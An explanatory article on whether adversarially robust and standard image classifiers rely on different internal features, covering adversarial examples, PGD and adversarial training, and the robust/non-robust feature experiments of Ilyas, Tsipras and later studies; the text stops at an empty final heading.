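# Do adversarially robust and standard neural networks decide by different internal features?

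## Robust training and what it means to use a feature

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time over many labelled pictures until the network's labels mostly match the given ones. The trained network works well on ordinary photographs but badly on photographs that someone has altered to fool it, even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Researchers can train robust networks, which partly resist such changes and still label ordinary photographs fairly well. This raises the question of whether robust and standard networks reach their labels in the same way.

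### Layers, units and activations

A network computes in layers. The first layer multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer does the same to the resulting list of numbers, and so on. Each number is the activation of one unit on that picture. Most image networks are convolutional, meaning that a unit applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture and so produces a grid of activations, called a channel. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, count a whole channel as one neuron, which makes sense because every number in the grid comes from the same weights.

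The final layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, the penultimate layer, which makes that layer much easier to analyse than the others. Early layers (near the pixels) supposedly respond to edges and gradients, and late layers (near the output) to whole objects or their prominent parts. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) start from this rule of thumb in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, but a network can depart from it.

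### Adversarial examples and budgets

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took correctly classified pictures and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network return a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every network and sample they tried. On AlexNet, a classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

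Random changes to an image do far less harm than deliberate ones. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason for the difference. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the shifts push the sum in the same direction and the activation rises by εmn. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.031 the activation rises by about 0.95. If shifts of the same size had random signs, they would mostly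 cancel, and the activation would typically move by around 0.017 (for weights of equal size).

Robustness is measured against a perturbation budget, which limits how much an input may be changed. A network can be robust under one budget and fragile under another. The most common kind, an ℓ∞ budget, lets each pixel value change by at most ε. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench, where the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Since digital images usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, these budgets allow changes of up to eight and four steps. Another CIFAR-10 track instead limits the overall length of the change (its ℓ2 norm) to 0.5.

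The usual way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ does worse on picture x with correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to nudge each one to make things worse. PGD takes a step of size α in that direction, and if the step has left the budget, it moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point:

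$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes, and Π moves the picture back within the budget. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε from the original picture; PGD repeats smaller steps, often from a random starting point inside the budget. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed picture. But when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures, the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better.

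### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights with a low average loss after the attack has done its worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The maximum is over perturbations δ of one picture, with the weights held fixed. The minimum is over weights, and the expectation E averages over pictures and labels from the data distribution D. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of training pictures, replaces the originals with the attacked pictures, and adjusts the weights as usual. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, but by Danskin's theorem the gradient taken at the worst perturbation is still a descent direction for the adversarial loss, provided the functions are smooth and the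 maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

The strength of the attack used in training matters. By training on the one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on digits attacked that way from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks overfit to them and had no resistance to PGD, so they trained on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps. Their robust network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same wide architecture after ordinary training. Robust accuracy is always measured under a particular attack, and their network's was 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD.

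These numbers have improved since. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison scores 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On average, though, the robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered pictures than standard networks of the same or a similar architecture, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. (About half of the 186 baselines use a related architecture because nobody had published the exact one, but all the ImageNet baselines use the same architecture.) This gap makes it harder to compare the insides of a robust and a standard network. The two give somewhat different answers even on ordinary pictures, and some internal differences may have more to do with the lost accuracy than with the robustness.

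### Useful, robust and non-robust features

What could adversarial training change, apart from the error rates? One influential answer is that it changes which features the network uses, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the word a precise meaning. Take a task with two classes, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a real number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance 1. How furry the picture looks could be one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it goes along with the label on average:

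$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is a robust feature, or γ-robustly useful, if it still goes along with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

with γ above zero, where Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the budget allows for x. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ from zero up. An attacker can turn such a feature against the label.

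When f is a weighted sum of pixels, the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget ε lowers y·f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (this is εmn again), so a feature with usefulness ρ has ρ minus that product left. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the budget is 8/255. If the absolute weights sum to 3, the drop is about 0.09 and the feature is robust. If they sum to 20, the drop is about 0.63, the remainder is negative, and the feature is non-robust. With half the budget, the second feature has about 0.19 left and is robust, even though its weights are the same.

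The classifier in this framework takes the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Standard training favours useful features, whether or not they are robust. Adversarial training penalises reliance on features that the perturbation can flip. Ilyas and colleagues supported the framework with experiments on altered datasets. They also pointed out a gap in its definitions, which would count the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one as a useful, non-robust feature. They argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation for their results, even though the definitions do not.

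### A pattern, a unit, and the use of either

A feature in this sense need not be a single unit, because a weighted combination of units is also a function of the picture. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues equate the learned features with the activations of the penultimate layer, which is convenient because the scores are weighted sums of those activations. Szegedy and colleagues found that the test pictures activating a given unit most strongly had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. The pictures that most strongly activated random combinations of units in the same layer had just as much in common. If that is right, a pattern that matters to the decision may not have its own unit, and one unit may respond to several patterns.

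A pattern in the images can predict the label, a unit or combination of units can respond to that pattern, and the label the network assigns can depend on that response. These are three separate facts, and it makes sense to say that the network uses the feature only when the third holds. Recording activations can't establish the third, because a unit can respond reliably to fur even if its response has little effect on later layers.

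To find out, one has to intervene by setting the unit to another value and observing the output. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of why this matters. In a small artificial network with two unrecorded hidden units, the recordings of all the other units depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 therefore produce the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64, however long one records, because both products are 0.32. Setting one of the hidden units once is enough to distinguish such cases.

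Zhang and colleagues did something similar with a real classifier. They picked out the 10% of units whose activations changed most under attack and scaled down their outputs. At 95% of normal output, the network became more robust and lost hardly any accuracy on clean pictures. At around 70%, clean accuracy collapsed, while scaling down an equal number of other units to the same degree had little effect. The network therefore needed the units that attacks disturbed most, though recordings of their activations alone might have suggested it could do without them.

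An interchange intervention is gentler because it swaps in activations that the network itself produces. Researchers run the network on a base input and a donor input, copy the activations of chosen units from the donor run into the base run, and check whether the output now follows the donor input. If it does, those units carry the information that determines the output.

### Two strengths of the claim

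The claim that robust and standard networks decide by different internal features can mean two things. The weaker version is that the two networks respond to different patterns in the picture. For example, one might respond to outlines and the other to fine texture. Researchers can largely test this without examining the networks' internals, by altering pictures and checking how the labels change.

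The stronger version is that the two networks compute the answer along different internal paths, through different units or connections. This could be true even of networks that agree on every input. In one such pair, built by He and colleagues, one network has feedback between its units and the other is a plain chain without any, but their outputs match exactly at the delay where they are read. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, makes the related point that language models with the same behaviour may differ in how complex a mechanism produces it. Elimadi tests this by adversarially training GPT-2 Small, perturbing word vectors rather than pixels.

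Robust and standard networks label attacked pictures differently, which is the purpose of robust training, so something inside them must differ. Finding an internal difference is therefore not a discovery in itself. Standard networks can also differ from one another. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks on one task, without adversarial training, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of units that carried the answer at least nine times in ten. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Before attributing a difference in internal paths to robustness, one would want to know how much two standard networks trained the same way already differ.

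### Three meanings of "sensitive"

Much of the evidence about where the difference lies concerns "sensitive" units or layers, and researchers use the word for at least three quantities.

- How much the unit's activation changes under attack. Zhang and colleagues average the absolute change over pictures. To compare layers whose activations differ in scale, they also divide the change by the size of the activation on the clean picture, which gives the sensitivity ratio.
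- How small a change to the unit's output is enough to flip the decision. This is the definition in Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, and here a smaller number means a more sensitive unit. In the penultimate layer it has a simple formula: the gap between the winning score and a rival score, divided by the amount by which one unit of extra activation closes that gap. No attack on the picture enters into it.
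- How much the network's robustness changes when one replaces the weights of a layer. Siddiqui and Breuel reset a block of layers to fresh starting values and retrain it, with or without adversarial examples, while the rest stays frozen. This is a property of layers and their training, and it says little about any single unit.

The conclusion can depend on which kind of sensitivity is measured. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training greatly reduces the first kind, but Suri and Evans find that the second kind is distributed in much the same way in a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

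A made-up example with two units shows how this can happen. An early unit h1 has activation 1.0 on some picture. It feeds a late unit, h2 = 20·h1 − 16, which has activation 4. The decision flips if h2 goes above 5. An attack raises h1 to 1.1, which raises h2 to 6, and the network makes an error.

The two measures rank the units in opposite order, although both calculations are correct. The late unit is more sensitive by the sensitivity ratio, because it has changed by 50% and the early unit by only 10%. The early unit is more sensitive by the smallest flipping change, because it has to move by only 0.05 to reach the threshold (20 × 1.05 − 16 = 5), while the late unit has to move by 1.

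Both measures also depend on how the network is written down. If we drop the −16 and raise the threshold to 21, the network makes the same decisions, but h2 now goes from 20 to 22, a change of 10%. If we instead record h1 on a scale a hundred times larger and divide the factor of 20 by a hundred, the early unit needs a change of 5 to flip the decision and looks less sensitive than the late one. This affects comparisons within a layer less than comparisons between layers. The change under attack divided by the smallest flipping change stays the same under every such rewriting. It is 2 for both the early unit (0.1 over 0.05) and the late unit (2 over 1), so by that standard neither contributes more to the error.

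Replacing the weights of either layer can remove the error on this picture. Suppose a new early layer still gives h1 = 1.0 on the clean picture but lets the attack move it only to 1.02. Then h2 reaches only 4.4, which removes the error without changing the late layer, even though the late unit had the larger ratio. We could instead keep the early layer and make the late one less sensitive, with h2 = 8·h1 − 4. This gives 4 on the clean picture and 4.8 on the attacked one, but whether it is a real repair depends on the other pictures. If clean pictures of the other class also have h1 = 1.1, no late layer that reads h1 alone can tell them from the attacked picture, and the early layer has to change.

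## Classifiers trained on only robust or only non-robust features

Adversarial training changes the loss but not the labels or the architecture. If it leads a network to use different features, then some features that lower the ordinary loss must raise the adversarial loss. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task where one can calculate when this happens. Ilyas and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs by altering the training images so that, as far as possible, only robust or only non-robust features would predict the label, and checking what a network could learn from them.

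### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

In the artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d + 1 numbers. The first number equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the others comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

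With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first number is a strong feature that gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others is a weak feature whose sign matches the label only about 51.2% of the time. But the noise in the weak features is independent, so most of it cancels when we average them. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

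So a standard learner does best by relying on the weak features. The most accurate rule adds up the evidence in log-odds. The strong feature contributes about 2.9 in either direction, while the weak features together typically contribute about 18. The strong feature can change the prediction only when the average of the weak ones is within 0.005 of zero. Including it raises the accuracy from 99.87% to 99.95%.

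Now suppose an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature against the label moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so their average gives the right label only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and it still gives the right label 95% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can use the weak features and still resist the attack. The attack shifts each weak feature by twice its mean, which gives the weak features the same distribution as those from the opposite class. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature is therefore indistinguishable from an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

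Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then:

$$\text{clean error} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = p\,b + (1-p)\,a$$

For a given clean error δ (up to 5% here), a classifier does best under attack when a is zero and all its mistakes are on inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then b = δ/(1 − p), and the robust accuracy is at most pδ/(1 − p), or 19δ when p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier reaches it by following the strong feature alone.

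### Why the robust learner drops the weak features

A linear classifier shows how adversarial training arrives at that solution. Suppose it gives feature i the weight w_i, and its score is multiplied by y so that a positive result means a correct prediction. A weak feature with a positive weight adds 0.03w_i to the result on average, but the attacker can subtract 0.06w_i, which leaves −0.03w_i plus noise. Any weight on the feature makes the worst case worse, so reducing the weight to zero lowers the adversarial loss. The strong feature adds 0.90w_1 on average and the attacker can subtract only 0.06w_1, so it is worth keeping.

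Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to get examples right by a margin. Their theorem assumes a slightly larger mean of at least 4/√d, which would be 0.04 here instead of 0.03. Ordinary training then gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training puts zero weight on every weak feature and gives an accuracy of p with or without an attack.

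The same arithmetic suggests, as a rough rule for other linear problems, that a feature is worth keeping only if its average agreement with the label is larger than the budget. Tsipras and colleagues checked this on MNIST with a linear classifier that distinguishes fives from sevens, using individual pixels as features and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Standard training put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Adversarial training reduced the sum of the absolute weights from 41.08 to 13.69, so the most an attacker could lower the score fell from about 8.2 to 2.7. It also raised accuracy on attacked test digits from 14.95% to 74.65%.

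They also ranked the pixels by correlation with the label and ran ordinary training, instead of adversarial training, on only the top few. The resulting classifier was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. So, at least for a linear classifier, the choice of features can be enough to produce robustness, and it doesn't matter much whether that choice is made through the loss or by a person.

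In the same study, the clean accuracy of a deep residual network on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% with adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. We would expect this if a larger budget rules out more features. With very small training sets, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and the loss appeared only as the training set grew. So the loss does not seem to come from a shortage of data, and in the artificial task it remains even with unlimited data.

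However, no classifier for the artificial task is both very accurate and robust, which may not be true of real tasks. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Adversarial training finds this classifier, but ordinary training doesn't because it also uses a predictive non-robust feature. Non-robust features can therefore make standard networks fragile without forcing robust networks to be less accurate.

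The sharp cut-off is also special to the task. Ilyas and colleagues analysed another one, in which the two classes are normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. The ordinary classifier gives each feature a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance, μ/σ². Robust training learns the same means but replaces each variance with a larger one:

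$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The formula holds for small budgets, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem. Suppose feature A has mean 1 and variance 1, and feature B has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Each feature alone predicts the label equally well, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But a shift of 0.2 can reverse the sign of B's mean, while it has little effect on A. The ordinary classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 10. With 1/λ = 0.1, the robust weights are about 0.84 and 0.73, so the robust classifier still uses B but relies on it far less.

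### Images rebuilt to match a robust network

With handwritten digits, one can delete the weakly correlated pixels. Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter. On CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training picture x with label y and record g(x), the activations of the network's penultimate layer.
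3. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its label, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its own activations are as close as possible to g(x). They used 1,000 steps for each picture.
4. Give the adjusted picture the label y. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result in the ordinary way.

In symbols, the third step looks for the picture x_r that minimises

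$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The starting picture is random so that the features the robust network ignores won't help to predict the label. Suppose x shows a cat and the starting picture shows a truck. After the adjustment, the robust network's penultimate layer responds to the picture much as it does to the cat, but the features that layer ignores are left over from the truck. Since the truck picture has nothing to do with the label "cat", those features shouldn't help to predict it. This assumes that the adjustment doesn't disturb them, which nobody can check directly.

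As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard ResNet-50 as the filter. They then tested every classifier on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures:

| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
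| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with the standard network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network in the third row was never trained on attacked pictures, yet it classified 48.20% of the test pictures correctly under attack at the smaller budget, compared with 4.49% for a network trained on the original pictures. Rebuilding pictures probably doesn't produce robustness by itself, because training on the control pictures, which were rebuilt with the standard network, gave similar clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

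The result probably isn't an artefact of a weak attack, because attacks with up to 2,500 steps and attacks with a different loss lowered the robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The results were also the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, which suggests that the rebuilt pictures don't simply encode the filter's weights.

The 48% robust accuracy is still far below the 82% that adversarial training achieves. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary pictures. At the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training pictures, 62.49% on test pictures rebuilt the same way, and 48.27% on the ordinary test pictures.

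Almost none of the robustness remains against larger perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks. The network trained on the robust rebuilt pictures reached 84.5% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network.

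They then used this new network as the filter for another round of rebuilding. The resulting pictures looked more like those rebuilt with a standard network than like those the new network had been trained on. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features. If so, the rebuilt training pictures favour robust features but still contain some non-robust ones, possibly because the two kinds are entangled. The experiment is still evidence that the choice of training pictures can make a standard network more robust, but I wouldn't take the third row as a measure of how well robust features perform alone.

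### Perturbed images with the attack's target as their label

In their other construction, Ilyas and colleagues try to make only non-robust features useful. They start with a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they choose a target class t and run 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this time lowering the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the true label. The picture looks the same to a person, but the standard network now classifies it as t. They then save the picture with t as its label, so the dataset seems full of labeling mistakes to a person.

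They chose the targets in two ways, and the difference between them turns out to matter:

- With random targets, t is equally likely to be any class. The visible content of a picture then has almost nothing to do with its label.
- With shifted targets, t is always the next class in the list. Every cat has the label "deer" and every deer has the label "dog". The visible content predicts the label perfectly, but it predicts the wrong one.

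A new network was trained in the ordinary way on these pictures and tested on the original test set, with unaltered photographs and correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly with random targets and 43.7% with shifted targets, while guessing would give 10%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect" and an ℓ2 budget of 3, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Training on the original pictures gave 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on restricted ImageNet. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got lower accuracies, 62.0% and 33.4%.

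These accuracies are surprising, especially for the shifted targets. There, a network that relied on the visible animal would call every test cat a deer and misclassify every test image. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it classify ordinary photographs.

### Whether robust features leaked into the labels

The result with random targets might instead come from robust features, which a small perturbation can shift slightly but not reverse. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label starts at zero, and the attack raises it to 0.1, which may be enough to learn from. If the labels are swapped, the agreement starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the opposite of the assigned label.

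In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a network could gain in this way. He trained a linear model on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be checked with a formula. With random targets, the model classified 23.5% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. With shifted targets, it classified 6.81% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. A deeper model might extract more from the random targets, so 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage. The shifted targets are therefore better evidence, even though their accuracy is lower.

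Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which the perturbations came from a robust network. A small perturbation rarely changes a robust network's label, so these pictures should contain few non-robust patterns that point to the target. When the targets were the true classes shifted by one, the new network labelled only 5.8% of the test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 65.5% when the test labels were shifted the same way, because it had learned to recognise the visible content and give it the shifted label.

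The corresponding figures for the network trained on perturbations from a standard network were 43.7% and 16.2%. When robust and non-robust features pointed to different labels, ordinary training mostly followed the non-robust ones. This doesn't show how a standard network weighs the two in an ordinary photograph, because the attack strengthened the evidence for the target class over 100 steps, and the non-robust patterns may well be weaker in unaltered photographs.

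### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture or trained on a separate sample of data. Shared non-robust features would explain this. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, every standard classifier relies on the weak features, so shifting those features against the label fools all of them. If standard networks for photographs also rely on the same non-robust features, a perturbation that alters those features should fool many networks.

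Ilyas and colleagues made the shifted-target dataset with a ResNet-50 and trained networks of five architectures on it. An architecture that learns well from this dataset presumably picks up much the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, so adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 should easily fool networks of that architecture with ordinary training on the original pictures. They found this both for attacks that aimed at any wrong label and for attacks that aimed at a particular one.

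The result is a correlation across only five architectures, and it doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network cannot learn the original task.

### What the altered datasets say about the networks

The results with shifted targets support two conclusions. First, non-robust patterns occur in ordinary photographs and predict the label well enough for a network to generalise from them alone, though less well than from all the features together. Second, ordinary training uses these patterns even when robust features also predict the training labels. The second conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about how the first network worked, because the new network was itself a standard network.

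The evidence about robust networks is less direct. Networks trained on images reconstructed from a robust network's penultimate layer became somewhat robust, while those trained on images reconstructed from a standard network's penultimate layer did not. The two layers must therefore preserve different information about an image, which supports the weaker version of the claim, that robust and standard networks respond to different patterns.

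None of these experiments locates the difference in a particular unit or layer. The rebuilding procedure matches all the activations of the penultimate layer at once, so it can't show which units carry the robust features or where in the network they first appear. The relabelling procedure uses the internal activations only to calculate the gradient.

A robust network could give the same results whether it never computes the non-robust patterns or computes them in its early layers, much as a standard network does, and gives them little weight in later layers. The classifiers in the artificial task are an extreme case of the second possibility, because the standard and robust classifiers receive the same features and differ only in their weights.

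### A test on biomedical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of everyday photographs, so the non-robust patterns could conceivably be an artifact of how people take, select or compress such pictures. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection: PathMNIST, PneumoniaMNIST, OctMNIST, OrganSMNIST and BreastMNIST. These cover several kinds of imaging, including tissue slides, X-rays, CT and ultrasound.

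They trained 16-layer wide residual networks (WRN-16-8) from scratch on 32 by 32 pixel images, so no features came from pretraining on other images. For each dataset, they trained a standard network and perturbed the training images it classified correctly towards random target classes, within an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images, labelled with their target classes. They also trained a robust network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack.

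The networks trained on relabelled pictures scored well above chance on all five datasets. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the separate classes) was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarially trained robust network did only slightly better on PneumoniaMNIST, at 83.68%. The standard network, which could use all the features, scored highest on every dataset, with 88.55% against the robust network's 76.08% on PathMNIST and 82.90% against 72.60% on OctMNIST.

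Under AutoAttack with the same budget, the robust networks kept a balanced accuracy between 57.45% and 73.85%. The accuracy of the standard networks and those trained on relabelled pictures fell to practically zero. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy on unaltered pictures changed somewhat, but the pattern was the same.

Mouton and colleagues used random targets, so some of their 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST may come from the leakage that Goh measured on CIFAR-10, in which the attack nudges robust features towards the target. The collapse under AutoAttack doesn't rule this out, because standard networks also collapse even though they presumably use some robust features. Shifted targets would make a stronger test. Still, the accuracy is so far above chance that leakage probably doesn't account for all of it.

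The study also tested whether non-robust features survive corruptions such as blur, noise or a change of contrast. On corrupted test pictures, the standard network's balanced accuracy was 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OctMNIST, while the robust network reached 45.78% and 60.90%. The networks trained on relabelled pictures mostly dropped to slightly above chance. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the network trained on relabelled pictures still did well on the corrupted X-rays and the robust network was not the best of the three.

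## Whether robust and non-robust features can be separated

The experiments on altered datasets treat robust and non-robust features as two groups, and are meant to make one group useless while the other stays useful. This works best if they respond to different things in a picture, but they might respond to the same thing. For example, whiskers are a good clue to the label "cat", but a small perturbation can hide them or draw them in, so a feature that responds only to whiskers is non-robust. A feature that responds to the cat's whole face also depends on the whiskers, but it can be robust because a small perturbation can't redraw the whole face.

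Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, hypothesise that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. Robust and standard networks would then both respond to a cat's face, for example, but rely on different parts of it. Alternatively, non-robust features may respond to dataset artefacts that predict the label but have nothing to do with the object, in which case a robust network ignores something that a standard network uses.

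### Non-robust features tested on robust pictures

To test the hypothesis, Springer and colleagues trained a network on non-robust features only and tested it on pictures in which only robust features should help. The network should do no better than guessing if its features respond to artefacts, but some of them should still help it classify the pictures if they respond to parts of the objects.

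They took both constructions from Ilyas and colleagues. The training images were adversarial examples labelled with the attack's target class, and the test images were rebuilt to match the activations in a robust network's penultimate layer. They trained one network on examples with random targets. Because of the leakage Goh had measured, they trained another on examples with shifted targets, where any robust features should push accuracy below chance.

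These are the CIFAR-10 results, where guessing gives 10%. The budgets are ℓ2 budgets, and refer to the training of the network used for rebuilding:

| Network tested | Original test pictures | Rebuilt with a standard network | Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | Rebuilt, budget 1/2 | Rebuilt, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Robust (budget 1/2) | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
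| Trained with random targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Trained with shifted targets | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The network trained with random targets scored at least twice as high as guessing on every rebuilt set. With shifted targets, the margin over guessing on the robust pictures was only one to four percentage points, though that is still more than the sampling error on 10,000 test pictures (about 0.3 points).

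The margin was larger on a nine-class version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel pictures, where the network trained with shifted targets scored between 18.4% and 25.4% on the rebuilt pictures. Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%, but 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories they merged into the nine classes are dogs. Unless they balanced the test set, a network could beat 11.1% by answering "dog" too often.

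The filter is also imperfect. Robust networks are not perfectly robust, so the rebuilt pictures could contain some artefacts too. But a more robust filter should let fewer artefacts through, and the accuracy of the network trained with random targets hardly changed between the filters with budgets of 1/16 and 1. So it seems likely that at least some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. The experiment doesn't show that most of them are, because that network's accuracy fell by about half between the original and the rebuilt pictures, and artefacts could account for much of what the network learned.

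### What standard and robust networks share

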